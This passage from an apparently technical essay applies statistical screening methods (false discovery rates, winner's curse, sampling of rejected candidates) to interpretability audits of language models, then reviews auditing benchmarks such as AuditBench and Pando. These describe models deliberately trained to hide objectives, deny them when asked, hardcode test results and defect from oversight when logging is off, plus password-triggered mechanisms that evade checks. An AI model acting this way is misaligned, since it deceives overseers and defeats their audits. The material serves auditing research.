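Using only new data in the second stage is simple and safe, because a harmless feature that passed the first stage by luck has no advantage in the second. *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses* (2026) shows that when the p-values from the two stages are independent, which its own method achieves in large samples, the second-stage procedure alone determines the false discovery rate (FDR). The first-stage threshold can then be set at any level.

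Pooling the two stages uses more data, but the finalists' first-stage scores are high partly because the auditor selected for high scores. Suppose the first stage passes the top 1% of harmless features and the second stage collects as much data as the first. If the auditor pools the data and applies an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, about 62% of those harmless finalists will pass.

Zehetmayer and Posch (2012), in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, correct for this by including the selection in the p-value. For a finalist with pooled score *z*, they calculate

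$$p = P_0\left(|Z_{\text{first}}| \ge c \ \text{ and } \ |Z_{\text{pooled}}| \ge |z|\right)$$

This is the probability that a harmless candidate would both pass the first threshold *c* and reach such a high pooled score. Candidates that did not pass keep their first-stage p-values. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then runs on all the original candidates, whereas an analysis of new data alone needs to correct only for the number of finalists. Pooling therefore uses more data per finalist but requires a stricter correction.

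In simulations, the extra data usually mattered more. The table gives the average number of true effects found when 1,000 of 100,000 candidates had a true effect and the target FDR was 5%. The figures for new data alone are calculated from the percentage gains that Zehetmayer and Posch report.

| Candidates passed on | Weaker effects, new data only | Weaker effects, pooled | Stronger effects, new data only | Stronger effects, pooled |
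|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 106 | 127 | 396 | 407 |
| 5,000 | 139 | 188 | 494 | 524 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 210 | 509 | 555 |

Pooling helped most when effects were weak and the first threshold was loose. When the test used only new data, doubling the finalists from 5,000 to 10,000 found almost no more of the weaker effects, because the larger correction cancelled nearly all the benefit.

The largest gains are less impressive than they look. Zehetmayer and Posch report improvements of up to 59%, and one of 58% came from a design with 50 true effects but room for only ten candidates in the second stage. The pooled method reported about 15 of the 50 on average. An analysis of only the new data can't report more than ten, but the pooled method can also report candidates that never reached the second stage. As the researchers note, such results are a sign that the first stage already had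 more data than it needed.

In those simulations, the researchers fixed the number of finalists in advance. The corrected procedure kept the FDR at 5% when there were more than five finalists, but with fewer, the FDR could reach 11%.

Another option is to run Benjamini-Hochberg at the first stage with a loose target and pass on whatever it reports. If the finalists are judged on new data, the overall FDR target is the product of the two stages' targets, under suitable conditions on how the tests depend on one another. A first-stage target of 50% and a second-stage target of 10% keep the overall FDR at 5%. This rule also lets a screen stop early if nothing passes. In the main simulations of this design, pooling found at most 8% more effects and sometimes slightly fewer. When true effects were rare, as dangerous mechanisms presumably are, the FDR rose to 7.3% in the uncorrected version. Zehetmayer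 and Posch fixed this by adjusting the p-values whenever fewer than six candidates went through.

Barrett and Nsengimana's simulations show a benefit and a danger of pooling. They split 697 people into two halves, tested 3,205 genes in the first half and followed up those that passed. A gene called *KDR*, which affected the simulated trait, passed the first stage in 165 of 200 runs. The final test detected it in 75 runs using only new data and in 146 using pooled data. But pooling also raised the number of runs that detected *OR2T34*, a gene with no effect on the trait, from 79 to 140. *OR2T34* happened to be correlated with genes that did affect the trait, so its signal recurred in both halves. Pooling strengthens any signal that repeats, including an artefact, so an auditor still needs counter-screens.

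### When one stage beats two

Splitting a screen into stages can also waste information. Rohlfs, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *One-stage design is empirically more powerful than two-stage design*, studied a method that runs two independent tests on the same families. The first uses the parents' DNA to predict each child's and checks whether the predictions are related to the trait. The second checks which variants the children actually inherited. In the two-stage version, only the ten markers with the best scores on the first test go on to the second.

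The researchers compared this two-stage method with two one-stage methods that combine both kinds of information for every marker. In 82 simulated data sets with 9,187 markers each, the two-stage method found the most detectable marker 66% of the time. The one-stage methods found it 85% and 83% of the time, even though they had to correct for 9,187 tests instead of ten.

One data set explains much of the difference. A marker next to a gene that affected the trait ranked second on the inheritance test but 457th on the screening test, so the two-stage method never ran the inheritance test on it. Another marker ranked fifth on the inheritance test and 1,257th on the screening test.

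The two-stage method was at a disadvantage in this comparison because all the DNA data already existed, so screening saved no money. The simulations also left out differences in ancestry between groups of people, which can cause false hits in the one-stage methods but not in the inheritance test. *Two-stage family-based designs for sequencing studies* describes a case where a two-stage design detected no more than a one-stage design but cost much less.

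This gives auditors another reason to combine scores that take little compute, such as activation shifts and gradient estimates, at the first stage instead of using one to filter candidates for the other.

Combining tests in the final stage can also make their order matter less. Joo, Tian and colleagues (2007), in *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs*, used two partly overlapping tests on simulated arthritis data. When one test screened and the other confirmed, they found 17 markers in one order and ten in the other. When the final stage combined both tests, they found the same 18 markers in either order, although the combined test needed a slightly higher threshold (4.547 instead of 4.512). However, only 14 of the 18 markers were near a causal gene, compared with all ten on the shortest list.

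### Why selected effects look too large

Reusing the same prompts to select features and to measure their effects makes the effects look larger than they are. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Suppose a feature has a true effect of $\mu$, measured in standard errors, and the auditor keeps it only if its measured effect is above *c*. Among the occasions on which it passes, its average measured effect is

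$$\mu + \frac{\phi(\mu-c)}{\Phi(\mu-c)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. With a threshold of 3, a true effect of 2 looks like 3.5 on average when it passes. A true effect of 6 still looks like 6, because it would almost always pass anyway.

*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse on estimates* found the same pattern in real data. Researchers randomly divided a large British health database 100 times and looked for markers linked to body mass index. In the runs where they passed the threshold, some markers had estimated effects up to five times their average. For markers with very strong evidence in at least one run, the excess was less than 25%.

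Inflated effects lead researchers to expect too many findings to be confirmed. In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) collected 1,652 findings from 100 genetics papers. Taken at face value, the reported effects predicted that 1,498 would replicate, but only 793 did. Correcting for selection with a two-sided version of the formula above lowered the prediction to 888. The rest of the gap came from papers that gave only a maximum sample size for the follow-up or ran it on people of different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was 458 replications, and 457 findings replicated.

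Language-model research has the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that when researchers try several prompts on one labelled dataset, the winning prompt's score will tend to be too high.

Because Wang and colleagues reused their 44 prompts, the effects of their final ten features are probably somewhat overstated, especially for features that only just made the list. In a partial check with a broader set of prompts, the toxic persona feature again led to more illegal recommendations but did not make the answers less factually accurate.

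To prevent this inflation, the auditor sets some prompts aside before ranking anything, chooses the features and steering strengths using the rest, and measures the chosen features' effects only on the prompts set aside, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. Prompts that share a topic or template should stay on the same side of the split, because near-copies, like the prompts about keys in the GPT-2 audit, share the same peculiarities.

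With a single split, a feature may narrowly miss the threshold because of which prompts happened to be chosen for screening. *Bayesian Mirror for False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) recommends repeating the procedure with several random splits. In each split, candidates that fail the screen get an e-value of zero, and the e-values of the others are scaled up to account for the selection. Averaging each candidate's e-values over the splits gives valid e-values for e-BH, and a candidate that fails the screen in one split still has the evidence from the other splits.

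Palmer and Pe'er point out that pooling the data gives more power to detect an effect but leaves the estimate of its size biased. An auditor could therefore use the pooled data to decide which features are hits and the held-out data to estimate how much each one matters.

### A better test or a bigger dictionary

The auditor could also spend money on improving the tests, which the analysis so far has treated as fixed. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that the drug industry underinvested in better tests. Between 1950 and 2010, screening became far faster and cheaper, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose almost a hundredfold. They suggest that the gains in speed were cancelled out because the tests became worse at predicting what works in patients.

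They call this quality predictive validity and measure it as the correlation *r* between a candidate's test score and the outcome that matters. It differs from reliability, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time. In their model, the scores and the outcomes together follow a normal distribution. If both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the laboratory selects every candidate that scores above *c*, the average true outcome of those selected is

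$$E[\text{outcome} \mid \text{score} > c] = r\,\frac{\phi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

Selecting the top 0.1% means a threshold of 3.09, for which the fraction is 3.37. With a correlation of 0.5, the selected candidates average 1.68 standard deviations above the mean. A test with a correlation of 0.4 can match this only if the fraction rises to 4.21, which requires a threshold of 3.98. Only one candidate in 29,000 scores that high, compared with one in 1,000 at the original threshold, so the laboratory would have to test about 29 times as many candidates to make up for a drop of 0.1 in the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have to test about 37,000 times as many.

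More stages do not necessarily make up for weak tests. Scannell and Bosley compared one test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, two that had 0.7 and three that had 0.6, with each set of tests equally correlated with one another. For each good candidate it found, the laboratory had to screen 14 candidates with the single test, 33 with the two tests and 70 with the three. A second test can even reduce precision if it mostly repeats the first and correlates only weakly with the outcome.

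The same model can also estimate misses, which matter more to an auditor than to a drug company. Suppose the 20 dangerous features are the ones with the largest true effects out of a million. The table shows roughly how many of them a first pass would catch in its top 1,000, and how many features it would have to send to the next stage to catch 18.

| Correlation with true effect | Dangerous features in the top 1,000 | Features to pass on to catch 18 |
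|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 150,000 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 60,000 |
| 0.8 | 14.5 | 3,900 |
| 0.9 | 19.1 | 500 |

In the earlier examples, the first pass placed 90% of the dangerous features in its top 1,000. By this calculation, that requires a correlation of nearly 0.9. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would save about 90,000 confirming tests.

A score that tracks danger more closely may therefore be worth more than a larger feature dictionary. This inference comes from drug discovery, and the comparison is imperfect. Adding molecules to a library can add new drugs, but adding features to a dictionary only describes the same model in more detail. That detail could still help if it separated a dangerous mechanism from harmless ones that had shared a feature with it, because the larger dictionary would then improve the correlation between score and danger. Real effects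 also may not follow a normal distribution. The numbers would be different if most features had no effect and a few had very large ones. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

The correlation between first-pass score and steering effect is the most important unknown. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured it across the whole dictionary, since they steered only with features that had already ranked highly. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between rank and effect, but they too were looking at features near the extremes of the ranking, and a correlation usually looks weaker within such a narrow group. Nobody seems to have measured how the correlation changes with dictionary size, or how many dangerous features any real model contains.

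Drug researchers have trouble measuring validity too, because they cannot give thousands of untested molecules to patients. Scannell and Bosley propose calibrating tests with standard collections of drugs whose effects are known. Planted models could serve the same purpose for auditors. Auditors also have an advantage over drug researchers, because they can steer with a random sample of features from the whole dictionary, including low-scoring ones, without harming anyone.

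## Estimating what the first pass discarded

In most screens, researchers follow up only the hits. In the HIV screen, Demeulemeester and colleagues retested their 409 hits but none of the other 25,199 molecules, so nobody knows how many good molecules the first pass missed. The same problem arises in feature screens when researchers steer only with the top-ranked features.

An auditor has to test some of the rejects to learn about them, because errors among the hits don't reliably predict errors among the rejects. Zhang and colleagues patched the neurons with the largest estimates, took the median error of those estimates, and used it to correct the estimates for the neurons they had not patched. This increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On the names task in Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the error, whereas the team's usual correction, based on a sample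 spread over the whole ranking, reduced it.

### A screen that retested some rejects

OXA-48 is an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. In *Discovery of Novel Chemical Series of OXA-48 β-Lactamase Inhibitors*, Garofalo, Prati and colleagues (2021) looked for molecules that block it. They tested 34,423 compounds once each and got 375 hits. They then retested the hits three times each, along with 752 compounds that had scored as inactive but belonged to the same chemical families as the hits.

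| Result of the first test | Compounds | Retested | Active when retested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hit | 375 | 375 | 264 (70%) |
| Inactive, same family as a hit | 752 | 752 | 35 (4.7%) |
| Inactive, all others | 33,296 | 0 | Unknown |

The first test found 264 active compounds and missed at least 35, so its sensitivity was at most 88% (264 of 299). If 4.7% of all the compounds that tested inactive were really active, the test would have missed about 1,600, and its sensitivity would be 14%.

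The second figure is probably much too pessimistic, because the team had chosen relatives of hits, and related molecules often behave alike. When the team later tested 2,003 new compounds related to its confirmed hits, 131 of them (6.5%) were active even by a stricter standard, compared with a hit rate of only 1.1% in the original library. But the data don't show where the true sensitivity lies between 14% and 88%. The team could have estimated it for the whole library by testing a random sample of rejects.

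Some of the 35 recovered compounds were probably artefacts, because a counter-screen for interference with the light signal eliminated 138 of the 299 active compounds. An auditor who counts misses should therefore put the recovered candidates through the same later tests as the hits, or the count will include false alarms.

Strong hits usually stayed active in the retest, but compounds near the cut-off could switch between active and inactive. Most of the genuine hits were near the cut-off, where the first test was least reliable. Every compound that appeared to block the enzyme by more than 100% was a false positive.

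### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share *p* of the rejects is dangerous. An auditor draws *n* of them at random, tests each one thoroughly and finds nothing. The chance of a completely clean sample is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The auditor can rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and the shortcut works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. After 100 operations without a particular complication, for example, its true rate could still be 3%.

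If 3,000 of a million rejected features are checked and none is dangerous, the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 dangerous features could remain. The next table gives the limit for different sample sizes and the chance that each sample would contain at least one dangerous feature if the million included five.

| Random checks | Dangerous features that could remain if all are clean | Chance of finding at least one of five |
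|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 14% |
| 130,000 | 21 | 50% |
| 450,000 | 5 | 95% |

Random checks are good at detecting a first pass that has failed badly. If the score were no better than chance and 2% of all features were dangerous, 300 checks would almost certainly find some. They are very poor at finding a handful of rare mechanisms. Even if each check took one unit of computation, like an ablation in the earlier example, 130,000 checks would take 34 times as much as the entire three-stage screen.

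In that example, the first stage sent 18 dangerous features to the next stage and missed two. An auditor who knew about the 18, then checked 3,000 discarded features and found none dangerous, could conclude only that the first stage's sensitivity was between 1.8% and 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the check never misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harmful events. If a check catches only a share *s* of the dangerous features it examines, the limit rises to about

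$$\frac{3}{ns}$$

Ablation and steering together caught about 86% of dangerous features in the three-stage example, so correcting for the ones they missed would raise the limit from 1,000 to about 1,170. The real limit might be higher, since a feature that the first pass missed may also be hard for the later tests to catch.

### A limit is not an estimate

An auditor might use the upper limit as a cautious guess at the number of misses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can mislead when the limit is used in further calculations. Suppose the auditor divides the million rejects into ten equal groups and makes 300 clean checks in each. The limit for each group is 1%, or 1,000 features, so the ten limits add up to 10,000. Analysed together, the same 3,000 checks give a limit of 1,000. Adding the limits inflates the total because it assumes bad luck in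 all ten groups at once.

The paper recommends that auditors state their beliefs before the checks as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the results. An auditor who starts by treating every share of dangerous features from 0% to 100% as equally likely should expect about 330 per million after 3,000 clean checks. If the prior instead averages 20 per million, with smaller numbers more likely than larger ones, the same checks lower the expected number only to about 19.

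The second auditor has learned almost nothing from the checks, which is reasonable because a clean sample was very likely anyway. The first auditor's estimate depends mostly on an implausible prior. Neither prior comes from data, so an auditor who uses one should report how the estimate changes under other priors.

### Checking near-misses more often

Nearly all the features in a random sample of the discards will have very low scores. If the first-pass score is at all useful, the dangerous features it missed will be more common just below the cut-off. In the bell-curve calculation used earlier to set the first threshold, about four-fifths of the dangerous features outside the top 1,000 were among the next 9,000.

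Suppose the auditor treats the 10,000 highest-scoring rejects as near-misses. The auditor checks 2,000 of them, and 1,000 of the other 990,000. With five dangerous features among the rejects, the chance of finding at least one depends on where they are:

| Near-misses among the five | 3,000 random checks | 2,000 near-misses and 1,000 others |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 20% |
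| 0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

This is a large gain in return for a small loss. But the sample no longer represents the rejects as a whole, so the auditor has to reweight the results. If feature *i* had a chance $\rho_i$ of being in the sample, the estimated number of dangerous rejects is

$$\hat D = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{found}} \frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

Each near-miss had a 1 in 5 chance of being checked, so each dangerous one found counts as 5. Each of the other rejects had a 1 in 990 chance, so each dangerous one found counts as 990. If the checks are accurate, the estimate is right on average, because this weighting makes up for the features' unequal chances of being checked.

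If the auditor finds only four dangerous features, all near-misses, the estimate is 20. Ignoring the weights would give 4 out of 3,000, or about 1,330 in a million. The estimate of 20 is fragile, though, because finding one dangerous feature among the low scorers would have raised it to 1,010. The 1,000 clean checks on the low scorers also cannot rule out up to about 3,000 dangerous features there, three times the limit from a fully random sample. Concentrating on near-misses therefore finds missed features more effectively than random sampling, but provides weaker evidence that few remain.

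The formula works only if every reject had some chance of being checked. In the OXA-48 screen, compounds unrelated to any hit had no such chance, so reweighting could not extend the result to them.

Sampling the parts that scored just below the cut-off can miss some of the first pass's errors. With a cut-off at rank 20, such a sample could easily have included the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of seventh. But the attention example, where the estimate was a fortieth of the true effect, could have ranked almost anywhere. An auditor can also run extra checks on parts with signs of an unreliable estimate, such as a query whose patch changes the attention shares a lot, or a neuron whose estimate changes when GradDrop blocks one layer.

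Zhang and Wang's reliability score may also be a warning sign. When they excluded the quarter of parts with the smallest true effects, the score ranked an unreliable estimate above a reliable one more than 97% of the time in every model they evaluated. However, calculating the score for one part takes more computation than patching that part directly, so it is an inefficient way to choose rejects.

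### Patching random groups of parts

Kramár and colleagues devised a diagnostic for AtP\* that tests many rejected parts in each run, rather than one at a time. It puts an upper limit on how large an effect any missed part could have, but it doesn't count the dangerous parts that the ranking missed.

The researcher first sets aside the parts with the highest AtP\* scores. A random draw then puts each remaining part into a group with a small probability *r*, which was 1% or 3% in the settings the team tried. The researcher patches the whole group at once, records the change in the output and repeats this with new random groups. For each part, the estimated effect is the average result of the runs that included it minus the average of the runs that did not:

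$$\hat I = \bar y_{\text{with}} - \bar y_{\text{without}}$$

If the parts' effects are additive, the other parts contribute equally to the average of runs that include a given part and the average of runs that leave it out, so the difference between the averages is that part's effect. Every run contributes to the estimate for every part, because runs that leave a part out are informative too.

Suppose the researcher does 10,000 runs with *r* at 3%. A given part is in about 300 of them. The output changes by 0.62 on average in those runs and by 0.50 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The estimated effect is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.029.

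The next step reverses the usual statistical test. Normally a researcher assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that. Here the hypothesis to reject is that the part has a large effect, of size $\theta$ or more. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\hat I|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{with}}^2}{n_{\text{with}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{without}}^2}{n_{\text{without}}}}}$$

where each *s* is a standard deviation and each *n* is a number of runs. For a $\theta$ of 0.2, *t* is 2.7 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the researcher can reject an effect that large. The smallest effect that the data reject at the 5% level is about 0.17, which is the 95% upper limit for this part.

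The researcher tests the hypothesis that at least one of the discarded parts has an effect of $\theta$ or more. The p-value is the largest of the individual p-values. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a part with an effect that large is missed only if its own test wrongly rules the effect out. The researcher then reports the smallest $\theta$ for which the hypothesis can be rejected at the chosen confidence level.

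The overall limit therefore has to allow for the part whose estimate is furthest off by chance. Even if none of a million parts had any effect, chance would give one of them an apparent effect of nearly five standard errors. With the numbers above, the overall limit would be about 0.19, and halving it would take four times as many runs. Even so, 10,000 runs would be enough to set a limit for all million parts, whereas patching them individually would take a million runs.

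### Results on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on the parts of Pythia models outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. They calculated limits at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence and compared them with the parts' true effects.

For one pair of prompts, AtP\* had left out a part with a fairly large effect, and the diagnostic identified the size of that effect reasonably early. In a second test, which averaged effects over many prompt pairs, AtP\* had missed no large effect, and the limit kept falling as the team added runs. This test also took much less computation than patching all 1,024 top parts on every pair.

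A limit that stops falling is therefore a useful warning. The researcher can find the part with the largest p-value and patch it alone, which would either confirm the miss or reveal a problem with the diagnostic. The team tested attention components and neurons, not SAE features, so an auditor would need to repeat this validation before relying on the diagnostic for a feature dictionary.

### When effects do not add up

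The limit depends on the assumption that patching a group has roughly the same effect as the sum of patching its members. If pairs of parts interact, the average estimate for part *i* becomes

$$E[\hat I_i] = I_i + r\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma_{ij}$$

where $I_i$ is the part's own effect and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the extra effect of patching *i* and *j* together. Suppose a part has an effect of 0.3, but patching it together with any of 1,000 other parts produces 0.01 less than the sum of the two effects. With *r* at 3%, the interactions subtract 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 from the estimate, and the part appears to do nothing.

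Interactions can also expose a part that individual tests miss. In the toy model with a main pathway *A* and a backup *B*, patching *A* alone on the trigger prompt lowers the score by 1, and patching *B* alone does nothing. Patching both lowers it by 10, so the interaction is −9. In the group test, the average estimate for *B* would be 0.03 × −9 = −0.27, which is a weak signal but not zero.

Smaller groups reduce the bias, but each part appears in fewer runs, so its estimate becomes noisier. If each group contained 1% of the parts, 10,000 runs would include each part only about 100 times.

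The test also assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. Kramár and colleagues inspected their data and found this broadly true, and they suggest a method that resamples it as a slower but possibly more reliable alternative. A part that matters on one prompt in a hundred would violate the assumption, because most of its effects would be zero and a few would be large.

### What the limit covers

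The limit applies to the prompts, the output measure and the division into parts that the researcher chose.

When the diagnostic averages over many prompts, a part's opposite effects on different prompts can average out to nearly zero. This might happen with a part that made a model lie to one group of users and tell the truth to another. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation was common across prompts in the names task. AtP\* avoids it by averaging absolute values, but the group test averages the effects with their signs. An auditor could run the diagnostic separately on each kind of prompt, though this would take more runs.

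The output measure was the log probability of the correct next token. A part could barely affect that probability but strongly affect what the model does twenty steps later. A limit for one direction of patching is also not a limit for the other. The team normally copied values from the reference prompt into the prompt that showed the behaviour. When they patched the other way on the names task, AtP\*'s rankings looked noticeably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

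How the model is divided into parts matters because the limit applies to each part separately. Even if no neuron outside the top 1,024 has an effect above 0.05, a mechanism could be spread over 200 of those neurons with effects of 0.04 each, which together would change the output by 8. Dividing the model into SAE features might gather that mechanism into one part, but only if the dictionary has a feature for it.

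None of this helps with a mechanism that the prompts never activate. Suppose that a part responds only to a password, and neither prompt in any pair contains it. The part has the same value on both prompts, so patching replaces that value with itself:

$$\delta = a' - a = 0, \qquad M(a+\delta) - M(a) = 0$$

The measured effect is exactly zero in every run and group. More runs would lower the limit and make the researcher more confident, but they would not show what the part does when the password appears. Spot checks on the same prompts would not show this either, even if they covered every rejected part.

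Testing more prompts helps only if some of them might contain the trigger. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic produce no bad behaviour, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its rate. A service with a million conversations a day could still have 300 bad ones. The bound doesn't apply to someone who knows the trigger, because that person does not choose prompts at random.

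## From internal evidence to a verdict on the whole model

A confirmed hit supports a narrow claim, such as "changing this feature changes the model's answers to certain prompts." A verdict is a claim about the whole model, such as that it is biased against AI regulation, or that it has no hidden behaviour that would make it unsafe to release. To get from a hit to a verdict, an auditor guesses what behaviour the feature might be part of, asks the model questions that should bring that behaviour out, and checks that it doesn't appear where it shouldn't.

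*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent doing this while investigating a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. Using an SAE, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and in 1 of 16 without it.

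No single experiment can support a verdict that nothing is wrong with a model. That verdict depends on how often the same audit would have found a hidden behaviour if there had been one, which researchers estimate by testing the audit on models with deliberately planted behaviours.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known test with human auditors is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. SAEs were one of several techniques the teams could use. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues credit the successes to teams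 inspecting which features were active.

The result shows that people can go from features to a correct verdict. But one model is too few to estimate a success rate, and the game included no harmless models, so it did not test whether the teams would have wrongly flagged one. The game is also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer cannot play again.

### AuditBench

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of the single model. The agent can start afresh as often as necessary. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, require a particular subject or user.

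The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers used two methods to train them to stop. The milder method trains a model on answers with the confession edited out, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalises the original confessions.

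The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions, and a grading model counts the run as a success if any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

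| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues many answers that already have a beginning | 51.6% |
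| The same three without a helper | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction for honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five internal tools were SAEs, honesty steering, steering towards confession, the logit lens (which translates an activation into the words it favours) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). They helped most on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On those models, the success rate averaged 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, both rates were about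 34%. On the models with KTO training, internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

The best tool also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Since the overall rate was 58.0%, the average for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. This matters for a verdict of "nothing found". Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that the audit never flags a clean model. If the audit's sensitivity is *s*, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden behaviour anyway is

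$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s)+0.9}$$

Passing the audit lowers the risk from 10% to 1.4% if the audit's sensitivity is 87%, but only to about 7% if its sensitivity is 31%. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired its behaviour can't tell which sensitivity to use.

The assumption about clean models is generous, because AuditBench doesn't include any. The agent always makes ten predictions about a model with one planted behaviour, so most of them are wrong even in a successful run. The benchmark measures sensitivity but not the false-positive rate.

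Repeating the investigation would help catch behaviours that the agent misses by chance. If it finds a behaviour in 1 run out of 16, ten runs have a 48% chance of finding it at least once. But ten runs also produce 100 predictions, and someone has to work out which are true.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers judged their output directly, but they did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

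Agents often underuse a tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. A helper model solves much of this problem by writing varied inputs automatically, which is why the same three tools did much better with one.

A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from a method that works. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries, it did so in only 37, because it relied on the summaries and asked the target fewer questions of its own. Petri did help the agent identify a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, raising the count from 17 to 41. Honesty steering also misled the agents, because it often made models report misalignment they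 did not have.

Finally, an agent can have the evidence it needs and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

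So the investigator is effectively one more stage of the screen, and it can miss a real hit that every earlier stage passed. Its error rate will probably change faster than those of the other stages, because it depends on the agent. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to need less help with their tools as they improve.

### When the model can explain itself

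An auditor with internal tools can usually talk to the model as well, so the auditor may succeed without the tools having helped. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate the contribution of internal tools from that of conversation. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input has ten labelled fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might defect from oversight only if logging is off and the level of oversight is low.

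A third of the models learned to explain their decisions honestly, a third learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong fields, and a third weren't trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model, plus the output of one tool on the same ten inputs, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

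| Added to the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No training in explanation | Misleading explanations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores (relevance patching) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the model works best if it explains itself honestly. If it doesn't, gradient scores add about four or five points and the other internal tools add almost nothing. Gradient scores helped more with identifying which fields the rule used. For models with no training in explanation, they raised the identification score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly named fields, from 62% to 78%. Some of this gain didn't carry over to the predictions because the agent still had to work out the exact thresholds.

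Zhong and colleagues also found that gradient scores varied mainly with whether a field affected the decision, whereas logit lens results varied mainly with which field it was. SAE scores did no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the others. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients predict the effects of interventions much better than feature activity does. It also suggests that a gradient score is the better first pass when the auditor can specify a decision to explain.

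### Reading one model against several others

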